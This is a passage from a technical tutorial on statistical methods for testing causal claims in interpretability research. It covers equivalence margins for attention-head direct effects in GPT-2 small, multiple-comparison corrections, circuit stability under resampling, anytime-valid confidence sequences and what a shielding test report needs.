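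### The size of the total effect

A small direct effect should count as evidence of shielding only if A's total effect is well above the margin. A margin of 0.1 logits is small compared with a total effect of 3 logits, but not compared with one of 0.11. For example, patching head 5.8 in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's lead by only 0.106 logits on average, so its mean total effect is barely above that margin even with no other head held fixed.

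Requiring the direct effect to be less than, say, 10% of the total effect is an unreliable test when the total is close to zero. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* estimated that a mediator carried 38.1% of an effect on one liver enzyme, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. The estimated total effect was −0.0019 and the indirect effect −0.0033, so dividing the indirect effect by the total would have given 174%. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* adds that the share mediated can fall below zero or rise above one, and that it can look impressive even when the effects are trivial.

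A researcher can set a relative margin without dividing one effect by the other. Let D be A's direct effect for a given input and T its total effect, with T positive on average. The mean direct effect is smaller in magnitude than a tenth of the mean total effect if the mean of D − 0.1T is below zero and the mean of D + 0.1T is above zero. Two one-sided tests can check these conditions.

### Searching many pairs

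GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, or 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Testing each pair on 400 inputs, with the later head held at two values, would take about 7.6 million patched runs. If every pair had a direct effect exactly at the margin, 5% of them, or about 475, would pass a single equivalence test by chance.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 9,504 tests, the interval in our example has to extend 4.41 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645:

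0.02 ± 4.41 × 0.025 = −0.09 to 0.13

This no longer fits inside the margin. With the same mean and standard deviation, about 760 inputs would be enough to pass. A less strict method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of errors among the pairs that pass.

The correction has to apply to the equivalence test. A researcher who instead tests for direct effects and corrects those tests will miss more real effects, because the threshold is stricter. Counting every remaining pair as shielded would then produce more false claims of shielding. No correction is necessary when one claim has to pass several tests, for instance with B at its clean and counterfactual values, because passing one of them by chance is not enough.

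A link missing from the map in Wang (2026), *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, doesn't show that two heads are unconnected. (This is not the Wang who traced the indirect-object circuit.) The map uses only the model's weights to score how well the directions each head writes align with those that later heads read. Scoring queries, keys and values separately gives 28,512 possible links among 9,504 pairs of heads. Wang kept only the 1,051 that stood out from others of the same kind, at a false discovery rate of 5%, but about 47% of all the possible links were significantly stronger than chance.

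Testing pairs one at a time can also miss a group's joint effect, which may be substantial even when each direct effect is negligible. Silencing five known induction heads removed 60.8% of GPT-2 small's ability to copy repeated text, while silencing the community of 30 heads that contains them removed 94.7%. Wang reports that the other 25 heads had almost no effect individually.

If the search also involved choosing B, for example by learning a direction, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on networks with random weights. If r out of R random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1). It takes at least 19 random networks to reach 0.05, even if none of them scores as well as the trained one.

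### How much patching scores vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much the results of circuit discovery change with the data. For the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, the researchers patched each connection in GPT-2 small separately on each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean. When they used a common gradient-based approximation instead of patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

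They then tested whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on these tasks and subject-verb agreement. They resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one, so identical circuits score 1. The average score was 0.561. It was 0.67 for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on greater-than. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to below 0.1.

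Average effects can still be measured despite these results. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error from 400 inputs is 2.5% of the mean. Much of the instability arises when a method applies a threshold to the scores to choose which connections to keep, because small changes can push a connection across the threshold. A connection's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect. In 330 circuits found for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, 464 connections appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

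The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Small circuits have difficulty meeting this threshold. Two circuits with six connections each, five of them shared, score only 5/7, or 0.71. Some of the Llama circuits were also poor approximations of the full model, disagreeing with it on about two-thirds of the inputs. And circuits with different connections may perform the same function. Makou and colleagues found that the connections shared by most of their circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

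Stability under resampling is also weak evidence of stability on new kinds of input. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranked attention heads in a model that processes images and text. The rankings from two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. But changing the type of query reduced the median overlap to 55, and measuring attention from a different part of the text reduced it to 49.

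### Stopping early and choosing tests along the way

An ordinary confidence interval is designed for a number of inputs chosen in advance. A researcher who checks the interval after every 100 inputs, and stops as soon as it fits inside the margin, gets many chances to pass by luck. Asiaee's method, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. This guarantee holds no matter when the researcher stops.

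One way to build the sequence is through imaginary bets. For each possible mean m, start with 1 unit of money and multiply it after each result x (a score between 0 and 1) by

1 + λ(x − m)

where λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out any m for which it does.

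Asiaee tested this on the Mary-and-John task by restoring the clean values of selected heads in runs on the counterfactual prompt. The score is the share of the lost logit difference that this recovers.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts needed to certify 90% | Prompts needed to certify 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

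A simpler sequence that ignores how little the scores vary needed 1,875 prompts to certify 90% recovery for the 13 heads.

This is a denoising result, so, as in the earlier gate example, high recovery doesn't show that these heads shield the output from the others. Asiaee also sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which hides patches that move the output in the wrong direction or overshoot.

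For shielding, a better score would be 1 if the direct effect on an input exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise, so that opposite effects can't cancel. In Asiaee's results, it took 64 tests to certify 90% agreement between the image classifier and an exact copy, and 125 to certify 95%. Certifying that the direct effect is negligible on 95% of inputs should also take about 125 tests if the effect never exceeds the margin in those tests. With a sample size fixed in advance, 59 would be enough, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests.

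The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures. They might draw 70% of the tests from the intended distribution and 30% from cases that look likely to fail, then give the oversampled cases less weight so that the average still estimates the original quantity. In Asiaee's experiments, this didn't reduce the number of tests needed. Showing that one explanation scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 when sampling was adjusted based on earlier failures. Certifying that another scored at least 0.90 took 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with adjusted sampling.

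### Finding the inputs on which a claim holds

When a claim holds on only some inputs, the next step is to find out which ones. Li and colleagues developed a way to do this for causal abstractions. They take inputs that the network answers correctly and patch between each pair in both directions. If both patches give the predicted result, they link the two inputs. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

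They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute

(o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃

where each variable is true or false. One direction in the network seemed to represent the answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. The method showed that it worked mainly when o₁ AND o₂ was false. In those cases the answer is just o₃, so the direction needed to carry only o₃. Adding o₁ AND o₂ to the small model as a separate variable and repeating the process recovered the full formula.

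One experiment in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct tested the claim that the model finds a person in a list of ten statements (such as "John fills a cup with beer") by storing the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The claim held mostly for the first three positions and the last one. Patching was 90% accurate in a group selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% accurate in a group selected by one that used the model's internal features.

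However, a high score within a group can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues also tested a set of directions meant to represent the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. In those pairs, the patch should leave the answer unchanged, so directions that do nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions separate a few major languages and don't represent language in general.

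The same approach could work for shielding if researchers grouped inputs by the size of A's direct effect. If the effect in our example were +0.5 whenever "Mary" came first and −0.5 whenever "John" did, grouping the prompts by name order would reveal both effects. But if researchers select only the inputs that passed the test, those passes aren't evidence of shielding. They have to describe the group without using the test results, then test the claim on new inputs that fit the description.

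### What to report

Epidemiologists have a 25-item guideline for reporting mediation analyses. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that most studies reported the main effect and how they measured the variables, but most did not give the uncertainty of the mediator's effect on the outcome or refer to a protocol written in advance.

A report of a shielding test needs similar details. The table gives them for an invented test of one S-Inhibition head and one Name Mover, using the numbers from our example.

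| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Components | A: the S-Inhibition head's output at the last token. B: the Name Mover's output at the last token |
| Inputs | 400 random prompts from a stated set of templates and names, including prompts the model gets wrong |
| Values | A from prompts with three unrelated names. B at its clean value, and at the value it takes when only A changes |
| Output measure | logit difference, with divergence as a check |
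| Total effect of A | 1.2 logits (90% interval 1.15 to 1.25) |
| Margin | 0.1 logits, less than a tenth of the total effect, chosen before the test |
| Mean direct effect | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) with B clean, and 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) with B at the other value |
| Search and stopping | the only pair tested, with the number of prompts fixed in advance |
| Failures | with B clean, +0.5 logits on 208 prompts and −0.5 on 192, so all 400 exceed the margin |

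Both means pass, but the last row shows that the Name Mover does not shield the output from the S-Inhibition head on any of the prompts.
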